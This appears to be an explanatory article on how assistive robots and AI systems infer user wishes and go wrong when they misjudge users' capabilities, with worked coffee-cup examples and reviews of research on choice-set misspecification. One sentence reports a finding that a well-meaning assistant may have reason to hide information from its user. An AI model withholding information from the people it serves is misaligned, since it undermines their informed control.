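# Assistive AI and Mistaken Models of Human Capabilities

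## What does an assistive system assume about what a person can do?

Assistive systems are machines that help a person with a task they have chosen. The term covers robot arms for wheelchair users, rehabilitation devices that guide a patient's limb, and software such as chatbots built on large language models. Most research on these systems is about how they can infer what a user wants. To infer this from the user's behaviour, a system must assume something about what the user was able to do. A *capability model* is the system's representation, explicit or implied, of what a person can do, perceive, know and check. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between that model and the actual person. A system overestimates people when its model includes abilities they lack, and underestimates them when it omits abilities they have.

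In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) had ten students at Virginia Tech use a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint robot arm holding a cup of coffee. The students wanted to keep the cup upright all the way across the table, but the researchers had coupled the arm's travel to its rotation, so moving the cup sideways also tilted it. The students could not show the robot the motion they had in mind, so a robot that simply copies what it observed will spill the coffee too.

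### From a movement to a wish

To do better than copying, the robot needs a *reward function*, a numerical description of what the person wants. Jonnavittula and Losey use a weighted sum:

$$r_\theta(\xi)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here ξ is one movement, from picking the cup up to putting it down. Φ(ξ) lists measurable features of that movement, such as how far the cup tilts and how long its path is, and θ lists the weight the person puts on each feature. Someone who wants the coffee to stay in the cup puts a large negative weight on tilt. The designer picks the features, and the robot has to estimate the weights.

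It does this by Bayesian inference. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate θ and shifts those probabilities towards the values that make the observed movement likely:

$$P(\theta\mid\xi)\propto P(\xi\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

All the psychology sits in P(ξ | θ), the chance that a person with these wishes would produce this movement. The usual choice in robotics is the *Boltzmann-rational* rule, under which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

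$$P(\xi\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi}e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi')}}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they pick at random, and when it is large they nearly always pick the best one. Ξ should be the *choice set*, the options the person could actually have taken. If the designer includes a level run in Ξ that the joystick cannot produce, a tilted run will appear to show that the person prefers tilting.

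The value of β, which represents how steadily the robot assumes a person steers, can greatly change what the robot infers from the same movement. Suppose a cup can be moved level or tilted. A person who cares about tilt values these movements at 1 and 0, while an indifferent person values them equally. The robot initially considers the two kinds of person equally likely, then observes one tilted run. With β = 1, the person who cares tilts the cup 27% of the time and the indifferent person 50%, so the probability that the user cares falls from 50% to 35%. With β = 5, the person who cares tilts it in fewer than 1% of runs, so the same observation lowers the probability to about 1%.

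### The assistance game

In the set-up so far the robot watches first and acts later. An *assistance game* is a formal model in which a person and a machine act together and share one goal that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an influential version. Both players receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action aᴴ, the machine's action aᴿ and the hidden parameter θ. The human policy π_H gives the probability of each human action for a given state and θ. The machine policy π_R has to work from the history of states and actions, since the machine cannot observe θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total

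$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person barely prefers paperclips, and the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely. If the person acts as though alone, they make two paperclips. The robot's average estimate of θ then rises to 0.75, and it makes 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they signal that they value the two almost equally, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each reduces the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but increases the value of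 the robot's by 3.2.

That signal exists only because "one of each" is on the person's list of possible actions. Someone whose equipment handles one product at a time has to make two of the same. If they make two paperclips, a robot that still expects the mixed option from anyone who values the products about equally will infer a firm preference for paperclips. The action list, written Aᴴ, is the most obvious place where the game includes a model of the person's capabilities. The parameter β represents noise in how the person carries out an action. Designers who drop θ and maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's own actions can influence the future state of the world, still need a capability model.

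What the person can observe is a separate assumption. In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which each player may see only part of it. The paper shows that if a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes with complete information than with less, even a well-meaning assistant can have reason to hide some. A designer who sets β too low may therefore build an assistant that hides information the user could have handled.

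Much goal inference also makes an assumption about the person's whole policy, treating the person as an expert who acts as if no robot were there. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze a case where this assumption leads the robot to build the wrong shape. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes, and the person does not want the one that is an L. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants and one of two good moves for the L, so the move can at most double the odds in favour of the right shape. A robot that starts by giving that shape a 30% probability can therefore reach only 46%, and it finishes the L whatever the person does. A higher β does not help.

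Their remedy is a robot that models people as choosing moves partly for what the robot will infer from them. This assumes that the user can also predict the robot's inferences. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to human cues even when its model of the user is inaccurate. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume even more of the person in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where they supply an algorithm for the human as well as for the assistant. That is reasonable in a proof, but it is a lot to expect of someone operating a robot with a joystick.

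### Four kinds of capability

*Available actions* are the commands a person can issue at all. A robot's gripper has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for angle. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) point out in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* that a user with a one-dimensional input device has to switch between six modes to control them all. In the everyday case of the tilted cup, the robot mistakes a forced movement for a chosen one.

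*Motor precision and strength* determine whether a device receives the command the person meant. A sip-and-puff device, which people operate by breathing through a straw, distinguishes hard and soft sips and puffs. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) lists difficulty regulating breath, fatigue, stress, and saliva in the straw as causes of corrupted signals. The same four signals both move the robot and switch its modes, so a puff that is too soft can switch modes when the user meant to move the robot.

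*Knowledge and perception* matter because people act on what they can see and understand. For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) spent twelve days in the home of a man with complete paralysis from a spinal cord injury, who drove a mobile robot with muscle signals from his forearms. He had trouble judging how far the gripper was from objects, he reported, and the researchers added two camera views. If a robot assumes its user can see the gap when the gripper stops short of a cup, it will wrongly conclude that he no longer wants the cup.

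The last kind is the *ability to check and correct the machine*. A user may see a spill coming but have no quick way to stop the machine, so Yang and colleagues kept a researcher nearby to do it. Users can also stop a machine by accident. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments used a feeding robot that succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure came from an accidental press of the stop button. Under *shared autonomy*, where a person's input and a machine's policy control one device together, the power to correct also depends on *arbitration*, the rule that sets how much each of them moves the device. A mistaken assumption about this ability is harder to notice with a chatbot. If it summarises a lease and the tenant says thanks, the system counts this as approval, even though the tenant had no way to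 notice a missing clause.

These abilities depend on the device and its software as well as the body. Nejati Javaremi and Argall gave three input devices to eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without. One of the eight could not use the joystick, and another, who needed a neck brace, could not use the switches in the headrest. How people issued commands depended strongly on the device, while injury affected only how often they sent joystick commands. Injury was also associated with differences in how smoothly the robot arm moved, but the injured group was much older (45 on average, against 27). Software can change what a person can do with the same joystick. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) describes a seven-joint robot arm that learns a personal mapping from a two-axis joystick to its movements after each user labels a few sample motions.

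Ability also varies within one person. In the home study by Yang and colleagues, the software recognised five gestures from the man's left arm with 91% precision and from his right with 77%. When the researchers reduced the right arm's gestures to three, accuracy there rose to 98%, but he had fewer commands. One day, after a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several cues. In the final week, his time to fetch a cup and drink from it fell by about 33 seconds a day. A model that treated his ability as fixed would not have accounted for the bad day or the improvement.

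### Wrong goals, slips and gaps in knowledge

A robot with an accurate capability model can still misread why a user tilts a cup. The user may be avoiding a lamp, for example, when the robot has no feature for lamps. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem, in which the robot's list of possible goals omits the user's actual goal. In one example, a person pushes the robot's arm down to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's list does not include distance from the table. The robot estimates β along with θ. When every goal on the list explains the push badly, the estimate of β drops and the robot gives the push less weight. This safeguard would probably miss the joystick problem, because "the user wants the cup tilted" may well be on the list and fits the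 evidence closely. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a wrong goal explains the input fairly well.

Emmons and colleagues treat the Boltzmann rule as a model of irrationality, in which a person has the better option but sometimes picks the worse one. Such random slips average out over repeated trials, but a physical limit produces the same result every time, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. In the calculation above, with β = 1, five tilted runs in a row lower the probability that the user cares about tilt from 50% to about 4%. Rehabilitation robots face a related ambiguity. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* (2026) notes that a patient may stray from the planned path either because they are aiming elsewhere or because they cannot follow it.

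Gaps in knowledge also cause errors that aren't random. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model a person who is still learning what they like in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. This person tries an unfamiliar option, has bad luck with it and goes back to the familiar one. A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like, and only makes random mistakes in choosing, will settle on the option they pick most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and robot can then stay with the worse option forever.

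### Where AssistanceZero gets its model of people

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant predicts both the person's goal and their next action, then searches ahead for helpful moves. The assistant trains with a simulated human, so someone has to supply π_H, the model of how the person acts.

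Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, and compared eight models of human behaviour. The model that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted real players' actions least accurately and overestimated their performance: after ten minutes it had finished 99% of a house, while people had finished 80%. The most accurate pure imitation model underestimated them, finishing 41%. The researchers settled on a hybrid called piKL, which plans ahead but stays close to the recorded behaviour, and it finished 75%. Assistants trained with the Boltzmann-style model, or with a second purely reward-seeking model, performed worst across the range of simulated partners. In a study with 16 new participants, the assistant trained with piKL scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

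This is good evidence that the human model matters and that recorded behaviour works better than a textbook formula, but it covers a narrow range of ability. The five players saw the finished house as a transparent overlay, so they knew the goal exactly and could check each block against it. Every simulated player has the same set of moves. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can pick up differences in skill between players, but it can only learn the differences that those five people showed. The model does not represent a player who can place blocks but cannot turn round quickly, or one who tires after twenty minutes.

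They also propose applying the method to language models, with a model playing the user, possibly after further training on real conversations. That further training appears to matter a good deal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found in a study with 283 participants that people preferred an assistant trained against a model told to role-play a user over the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. Training against a simulator built from real users' messages raised the figure to 58%.

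## How does a wrong assumption about capability distort what the system learns about a person's wishes?

A robot infers a person's wishes from what they did and what it assumes they could have done instead. The Boltzmann rule includes those assumed alternatives in its denominator, which sums e^(β × reward) over every option in the choice set. Adding an attractive option therefore lowers the predicted probability of every other choice. If the person did not take the added option, the robot lowers its estimate that they have the wish that option would satisfy, even if it was never open to them.

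### A spilled cup of coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey describe a joystick user who cannot help spilling at least three quarters of a cup of coffee. Suppose a cup can arrive with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its coffee, and this user can manage only 0 or 25%. The user does their best and keeps 25%. The robot starts by treating two wishes as equally likely. Under "keep" the reward is +k, where k is the share of coffee left in the cup, and under "spill" it is −k. Let β be 4.

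With the true choice set, a person who wants to keep the coffee ends up with 25% with probability e¹/(e⁰ + e¹) = 0.73. A person who wants to spill it ends up with 25% with probability e⁻¹/(e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.27. Observing this outcome therefore raises the system's belief in "keep" from 0.50 to 0.73.

Now suppose the robot assumes that all five options were open to the user. The denominator for "keep" grows from 3.7 to 85.8, mostly because of the full cup that the user could not deliver. The same 25% now has a probability of 0.03 under "keep" and 0.23 under "spill", so the robot's belief in "keep" falls to 0.12.

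| Options the robot assumes | Belief in "keep" after one run | After five identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 25% (the true set) | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0, 25, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75% | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

In this example the odds on "keep" after one run are e^(8(k − m)), where m is the middle of the assumed range. The robot compares the cup with that middle value, so it treats 25% as a good result if it assumed a maximum of 25%, but as a poor one if it assumed a maximum of 100%. Each further run multiplies the odds by the same factor, so more data makes the error worse. With five assumed options that factor is about one seventh, and after five runs the odds against "keep" are about 22,000 to 1. A different β changes only how fast the error grows, since the robot favours "spill" for any β above zero.

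Hardly anyone wants their coffee spilled, but if the alternative to "keep" is instead that the person doesn't care, the belief in "keep" still drops to 0.14 after one run and to about 0.0001 after five. Starting the robot off 99% sure that people want to keep their coffee only delays the problem. With "spill" as the alternative, the belief falls to 0.20 after three runs. The robot will then no longer try to carry a full cup, even though its arm may be perfectly able to.

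### Choice sets for other kinds of feedback

Robots learn from several kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each kind as a choice from a set of options and specifies that set. When a person compares two movements on a screen, the set is explicit and contains those two. When a person demonstrates a task, the set is implicit, and the usual assumption is that it contains every possible movement. Jeon and colleagues warn that designers may get an implicit set wrong because nobody observes it.

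Suppose a robot's model gives its user two options, pressing the off switch and doing nothing. A user who objects to the robot's movement values stopping it at 1 and letting it run at 0, a user who approves has the opposite values, and β is again 4. The objector lets the robot run only 2% of the time and the approver 98% of the time, so one run without a press raises the estimated probability of approval from 50% to 98%. If the user cannot reach the switch, doing nothing was the only option, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

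Robots can also learn from the state of a room. In one case Jeon and colleagues discuss, a robot finds an untrodden carpet next to a paved path and infers that people have avoided the carpet on purpose. That inference would be wrong in the home of someone whose wheelchair sticks on carpet. Jeon and colleagues also propose treating the kind of feedback a person gives as evidence. If someone switches the robot off, it also learns that they chose not to correct it by hand or talk to it. With a user whose only control is one switch, the robot would draw a false conclusion from this.

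Comparisons avoid much of the difficulty, because the user only has to watch two movements and judge them. In tests, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. For someone who cannot demonstrate the task well, though, it may make sense to start with comparisons.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) was the first systematic study of this error. In its opening example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

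Freedman and colleagues sort the errors by how the robot's list of the person's options differs from the real options, and by whether the person can take the best option found in either set. The letter A means that the person can, and B that only the robot's list contains it. The number 1 means that the list only omits real options, 2 that it only adds options the person doesn't have, and 3 that it does both. There is no class B1, because a list without added options cannot contain a best option that is out of the person's reach. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases where the person does something missing from the robot's list, since this would reveal the error and the robot could fall back on some safe behaviour.

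The experiments used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and some squares contain lava. The robot can move in eight directions and has 35 steps. The true reward assigns weights to reaching the goal, touching lava and the number of steps taken. The robot knows the goal's weight and has to infer the other two from one demonstration. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, giving 24 cases per class. A simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own set.

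They then measured *regret*, which is how much true reward the robot loses by using the assumed set for its inference instead of the person's real one. A negative figure means the wrong set happened to produce better behaviour.

| Class | Robot's assumed options | Can the person take the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | only some of the person's | yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
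| A2 | all of the person's, plus others | yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | some of the person's, plus others | yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | all of the person's, plus others | no | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | some of the person's, plus others | no | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The coffee drinker belongs in B2. The robot's list includes everything they can do, along with a full cup that they cannot deliver.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The mean in B3 depends heavily on a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. Without that one case, the mean would be about 1.07, still well above the figure for B2. With only 24 cases and so much spread, neither B mean is clearly distinguishable from zero by the usual statistical standard. Freedman and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is stronger evidence than the averages.

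A robot makes its worst inference when the person's choice is the worst option on its list. This cannot happen in the A classes, because the person picks the best option. In B2 the robot's list includes everything the person turned down, so if they had any choice, it contains something worse than what they picked, but in B3 it may contain nothing worse. One simulated person had two bad routes available and took the one with slightly less lava. A B2 robot, whose list included both routes and some shorter ones, correctly inferred that the person disliked lava but wrongly inferred that they liked long routes. Apart from the route the person took, a B3 robot's list held only shorter routes with less lava. It inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when they actually wanted a short walk through as little as possible.

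Something similar happens in the coffee example. Suppose the robot assumes that the user could have kept 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, and leaves out the empty cup. Then 25% becomes the worst possible result, and the robot's belief in "keep" falls to 0.05, lower than the 0.12 in the B2 version. The robot already favors the wrong wish in B2 because it has only two opposite wishes to choose between. With several weights to infer, it can get some right and others wrong.

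In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, rather than a random set of routes. This is a plausible human habit, since people tend to hear "goal" as "the place to finish". The robot's list had one more route, which avoided the lava altogether and never reached the goal. The person gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava, and the robot took this as a rejection of the safe route. The regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that one extra option can be enough to mislead the robot. In the coffee example, adding only the full cup to the true set lowers the belief in "keep" from 0.73 to 0.15.

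The person in that grid was physically able to take the safe route but never thought of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines a similar case in driving. It points out that standard methods assume people have unlimited attention, so they can explain a driver who overlooks a patch of ice only by changing the wishes they attribute to the driver, for example by adding a bonus for driving over ice.

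### Do the errors cancel out?

The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and so are the effects on confidence: on average A1 made the robot too sure of its conclusion and A2 made it too unsure by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected regret is exactly zero. Take two choice sets, X and Y, and suppose the person would give the same demonstration c with either. Let R(X, c) be the true reward the robot earns after interpreting c with the set X. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, then

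$$\text{Regret}(X,Y)=R(X,c)-R(Y,c)=-\text{Regret}(Y,X)$$

The robot gains as much when the sets are swapped as it loses in this case. If both cases are equally likely, the gains and losses average to zero.

Assistive robots rarely meet these conditions. Standard methods assume that the user can give any demonstration the robot's own mechanics allow, a criticism Jonnavittula and Losey make of earlier work. A robot built this way will often overestimate which movements a user can make and will hardly ever underestimate them.

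The theorem also requires the person to do the same thing whichever set of options they have. A shopper who wants the large packet and sees it will buy it whether or not they also notice a third brand. But the coffee drinker would act differently with a better joystick, delivering a full cup. The proof doesn't apply when a limitation changes what someone does, and those cases matter most for disabled users.

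Even where the conditions hold, the regret of zero is an average over many people. One user's robot may work better by luck while another's works worse, and the first user's gain doesn't help the second. Regret also compares the robot with one that knows the person's true set of options but has seen only what the person could show it. Someone with only two bad routes to choose from may teach even that robot little, and regret doesn't count this loss.

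Freedman and colleagues say that random choice sets are "not a realistic model" and plan to use real human biases in later work. They suggest that designers should lean towards long lists of assumed options, which make A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs, however, support short lists.

### The same error in economic data

All the people in those experiments are simulated, but economists face the same problem with real decisions because they use much the same formula to infer preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) studies households' choices of car insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. A household that considered the alternatives and still paid a higher premium for a low deductible seems afraid of risk. But the insurer may have quoted only some of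 the deductibles, or the household may have ruled out the high ones because it had no savings to cover them.

The researchers assumed that each household had considered at least some minimum number of deductibles, but not necessarily all of them. They found that they could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if those households had not considered every option. Low risk aversion could then account for the data, whereas some earlier studies had reported levels that seemed implausibly high. At least a quarter of households were close to indifferent to risk. The finding depends on a particular theory of how people weigh risks, and the researchers could not see which deductibles a household had considered.

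A robot that assumes this little about a person's capabilities may learn nothing about their wishes. Suppose it knows only that the coffee drinker had at least two of the five options and took the best one available. Someone who wants to keep the coffee could then end up with anything except an empty cup, and someone who wants to spill it with anything except a full one. A cup with 25% left fits both, so the robot can't tell which the person wanted. Barseghyan and colleagues could still narrow down the answer because they could compare patterns across many households, but a home robot has only one user.

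Allowing for unknown choice sets, the options each person actually considers, can change which option people seem to like best. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of sales each brand would have if every shopper considered every brand. In one market, when the model treated choice sets as known, brand K came first with 29% and brand O came fourth with 17%. When the model allowed for unobserved choice sets, O rose to first with 50% and K fell to fourth with 10%.

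Leaving options out of the denominator does not always cause errors. In 1978 the economist Daniel McFadden showed that researchers can work from a sample of a very large choice set if they correct for how they drew the sample. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that a survey of the field had dropped this correction, which cancels out only in special cases, such as when every unchosen option has the same chance of entering the sample. Sampling is useful in robotics because no computer can add up a term for every possible movement of an arm. But McFadden's result applies to samples of what the person could really have done, so it does not cover a robot that samples from movements the person could never make.

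Guevara also works out when a person's past choices can be used in place of their choice set. The person's behaviour, their options and the features of those options must stay the same, and there must be enough past choices to show how often they pick each option. These conditions are plausible for a weekly supermarket shop, but less so for using a gripper when the person's control of it changes after a night without sleep.

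### When small errors stay small

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right conclusions about the person's wishes. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero when the model predicts every action probability correctly and grows as the predictions get worse.

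A tiny error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a huge error about what that person wants. For any recorded set of continuous actions, one can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but wants something quite different from what the robot infers. This person must depart sharply from the model at exactly the recorded actions and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to imagine a real user who fits the description.

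The encouraging result puts a ceiling on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ* is what the person wants, θ̃ is what the robot infers, D is the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into, and c measures how strongly an action indicates one particular wish. As the model improves, the upper bound falls in proportion. The proof requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as a wish gets stronger, it must not become likely again as the wish gets stronger still. The paper gives a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when the goal's value is low or high, but not when it is in between.

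The coffee example satisfies the condition, but the ceiling on the squared error is too high to be useful. When the robot's list contains all of the person's options and some extra ones, the divergence equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two denominators, here ln(85.8/3.7) ≈ 3.1. If the wish is a number from −1 for "spill" to +1 for "keep", the ceiling is about 32, although the largest possible squared error is 4. With unlimited demonstrations from this user, the robot would settle on about −0.8. In this example, wrongly assuming a few extra options produces a large error in prediction.

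Hong and colleagues also tested their result on people. Ten volunteers played a video game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect player. The closer the robot's model was to the human one, the better the robot inferred where the pad was. This is encouraging, but the human model is an average of ten people, and the intermediate models differ only in how close they are to that average. The experiment did not test a model that fits most people well and one person badly.

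A person with a limitation can still teach a robot well if the robot's model accounts for it. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrational behaviour and compared robots given the correct model of the person with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann rule. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one case, a person who looks only four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because they don't see a bigger one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that the two are worth about the same. The coffee drinker's behaviour is also informative once the robot's model includes their limit, and five spilled cups bring its belief in "keep" to 0.993.

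Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between wishes. Doubling every reward can greatly increase that distance without changing what the person prefers, and two sets of tiny rewards can be close together even if they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

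A wrong β does no harm by this measure. The Boltzmann rule always multiplies β by the reward, so a robot with the wrong β learns the same wishes on a different scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. In the earlier example, β did strongly affect what a robot concluded from one tilted cup, but there the designer had fixed the scale of the rewards in advance, and the robot had seen only one run.

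An error about what the person's actions cause is more serious. Capability errors often take this form. For example, a push on the joystick may move the cup less smoothly than the robot assumes. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error of this kind removes any guarantee that the inferred wishes will be close to the real ones. Suppose the robot assumes that each push has a 10% chance of spilling some coffee. A reward of −9 for a spill and +1 for a clean push then averages zero, so the robot could multiply both rewards by a thousand, add them to the wishes it infers and still predict exactly the same behaviour. If the real chance is 11%, the added rewards average −100 per push, which may outweigh everything the person cares about.

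This depends on the robot being free to consider such strange rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still included. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, such as tilt and path length, its terms are unlikely to cancel out so neatly. But the coffee example has only one feature and still goes wrong, so restricting the rewards is not always enough.

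They also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee a good answer when its predictions are slightly off. This result matters less because it relies on people who barely care about the outcome, and misreading them does them little harm. Someone who very slightly wants the coffee kept behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly wants it spilled, yet the distance measure treats their wishes as opposites. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concede that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice.

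Their most useful result for capability is that, under the Boltzmann rule, the error stays small exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with nearly the same wishes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from a similar assumption and shows that the inferred wishes then work about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour would. Someone who is slightly mistaken about the task meets the condition. The coffee drinker does not, because among people who could deliver a full cup, those who behave most like the drinker want the coffee spilled.

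Even that resemblance is imperfect, so the robot could notice its mistake. At −0.8 its model predicts an empty cup on 56% of runs, but this user leaves one on only 27% and never keeps half. If the robot checked how well its best explanation fitted the data, as well as which explanation fitted best, it would have reason to doubt its list of possible explanations.

Another approach is to watch people do tasks where their wishes are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes this because the same behaviour can usually fit many combinations of wishes and ways of acting on them. A carer could ask the user to carry a cup of water as level as they can, and the amount spilled would be evidence of how well they control the joystick. These extra tasks take the user time and effort, and they may need repeating when the user's control changes.

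## Is it safer to overestimate or underestimate what a person can do?

No designer will get every user's choice set right, so it helps to know which mistake does less harm. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a robot should err on the side of underestimating what its user can do. Freedman and colleagues instead advise designers to assume a large choice set. Both papers date from 2020 and use the same learning rule.

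### Certain and wrong, or none the wiser

Jonnavittula and Losey prove their main results for a user who always picks the best option available and a robot that expects this. For any given wish, the robot then assigns probability 1 to the option on its list that best satisfies that wish, and 0 to any other choice. If the user makes a choice with probability 0 under a wish, the robot permanently rules out that wish.

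Suppose the joystick user wants to keep the coffee, can deliver only 0 or 25% of it, and delivers 25%. The robot considers three possible wishes, "keep", "spill" and "quarter", and starts by giving each a probability of one third. "Quarter" means the person wants exactly a quarter of a cup, perhaps to swallow a pill. Without this wish, a robot that expected a perfect choice from all five options could not explain a quarter-full cup.

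| Options the robot assumes | "Keep" | "Quarter" | "Spill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 25% (the true set) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With all five options on its list, the robot concludes that anyone who wanted to keep the coffee would have delivered a full cup. It becomes certain of the wrong wish, which is the worst case in Proposition 2. If 25% is the only option on the list, it is the best choice under every wish, so the robot learns nothing, which is the worst case for underestimation (Proposition 3). A robot that only leaves options out never rules out the person's true wish, because the best of the person's real options is also the best of any smaller set that includes it.

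Proposition 1 is about the robot's confidence, measured by entropy, which is zero when the robot is certain and rises as its belief spreads over more wishes. Compared with knowing the true set, overestimating the user never raises the entropy, and underestimating them never lowers it. In the table, the entropy is 0 bits for the longest list, 1 bit for the true one and 1.58 bits for the shortest.

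A robot that learns nothing can still do harm, because it keeps the designer's initial guess about what the user wants, however often the user demonstrates the task. This is better than becoming certain of the wrong wish if the guess was reasonable and the robot acts cautiously while unsure. The propositions cover only what the robot believes, so they don't establish whether it will act cautiously.

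A patient designer might hope that users will reveal their own choice sets over time. Proposition 4 shows why this takes too long. If a person has n options, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that N demonstrations will include a given worst option is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-2+e^{\beta}}{n-1+e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

Suppose someone can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and β is 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, they tilt the mug 148 times out of 149. The chance that they flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%, and it takes more than 100 demonstrations for that chance to reach 50%. A robot that assumes the person can do only what it has seen them do learns nothing until they flip the mug, because it has only one option to consider.

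### Comparing a movement with simpler versions of itself

The algorithm that Jonnavittula and Losey propose builds the list from each user's own demonstrations. It treats what the user showed as roughly the limit of what they can do, and compares it with movements that would have been easier to produce. Some of these are noisier: the robot adds small random deformations to the path, as if the user had nudged the joystick the wrong way. Others are sparser, meaning that they use fewer commands. The robot finds them by solving

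$$U^*=\arg\min_U\;\lVert\xi-g(U)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert U\rVert_1^2$$

where U is a sequence of joystick commands and g(U) is the movement that results. The first term keeps the new movement close to the demonstration ξ, the second penalises commands, and λ sets the balance between them. For more constant versions, the second term penalises changes from one command to the next instead.

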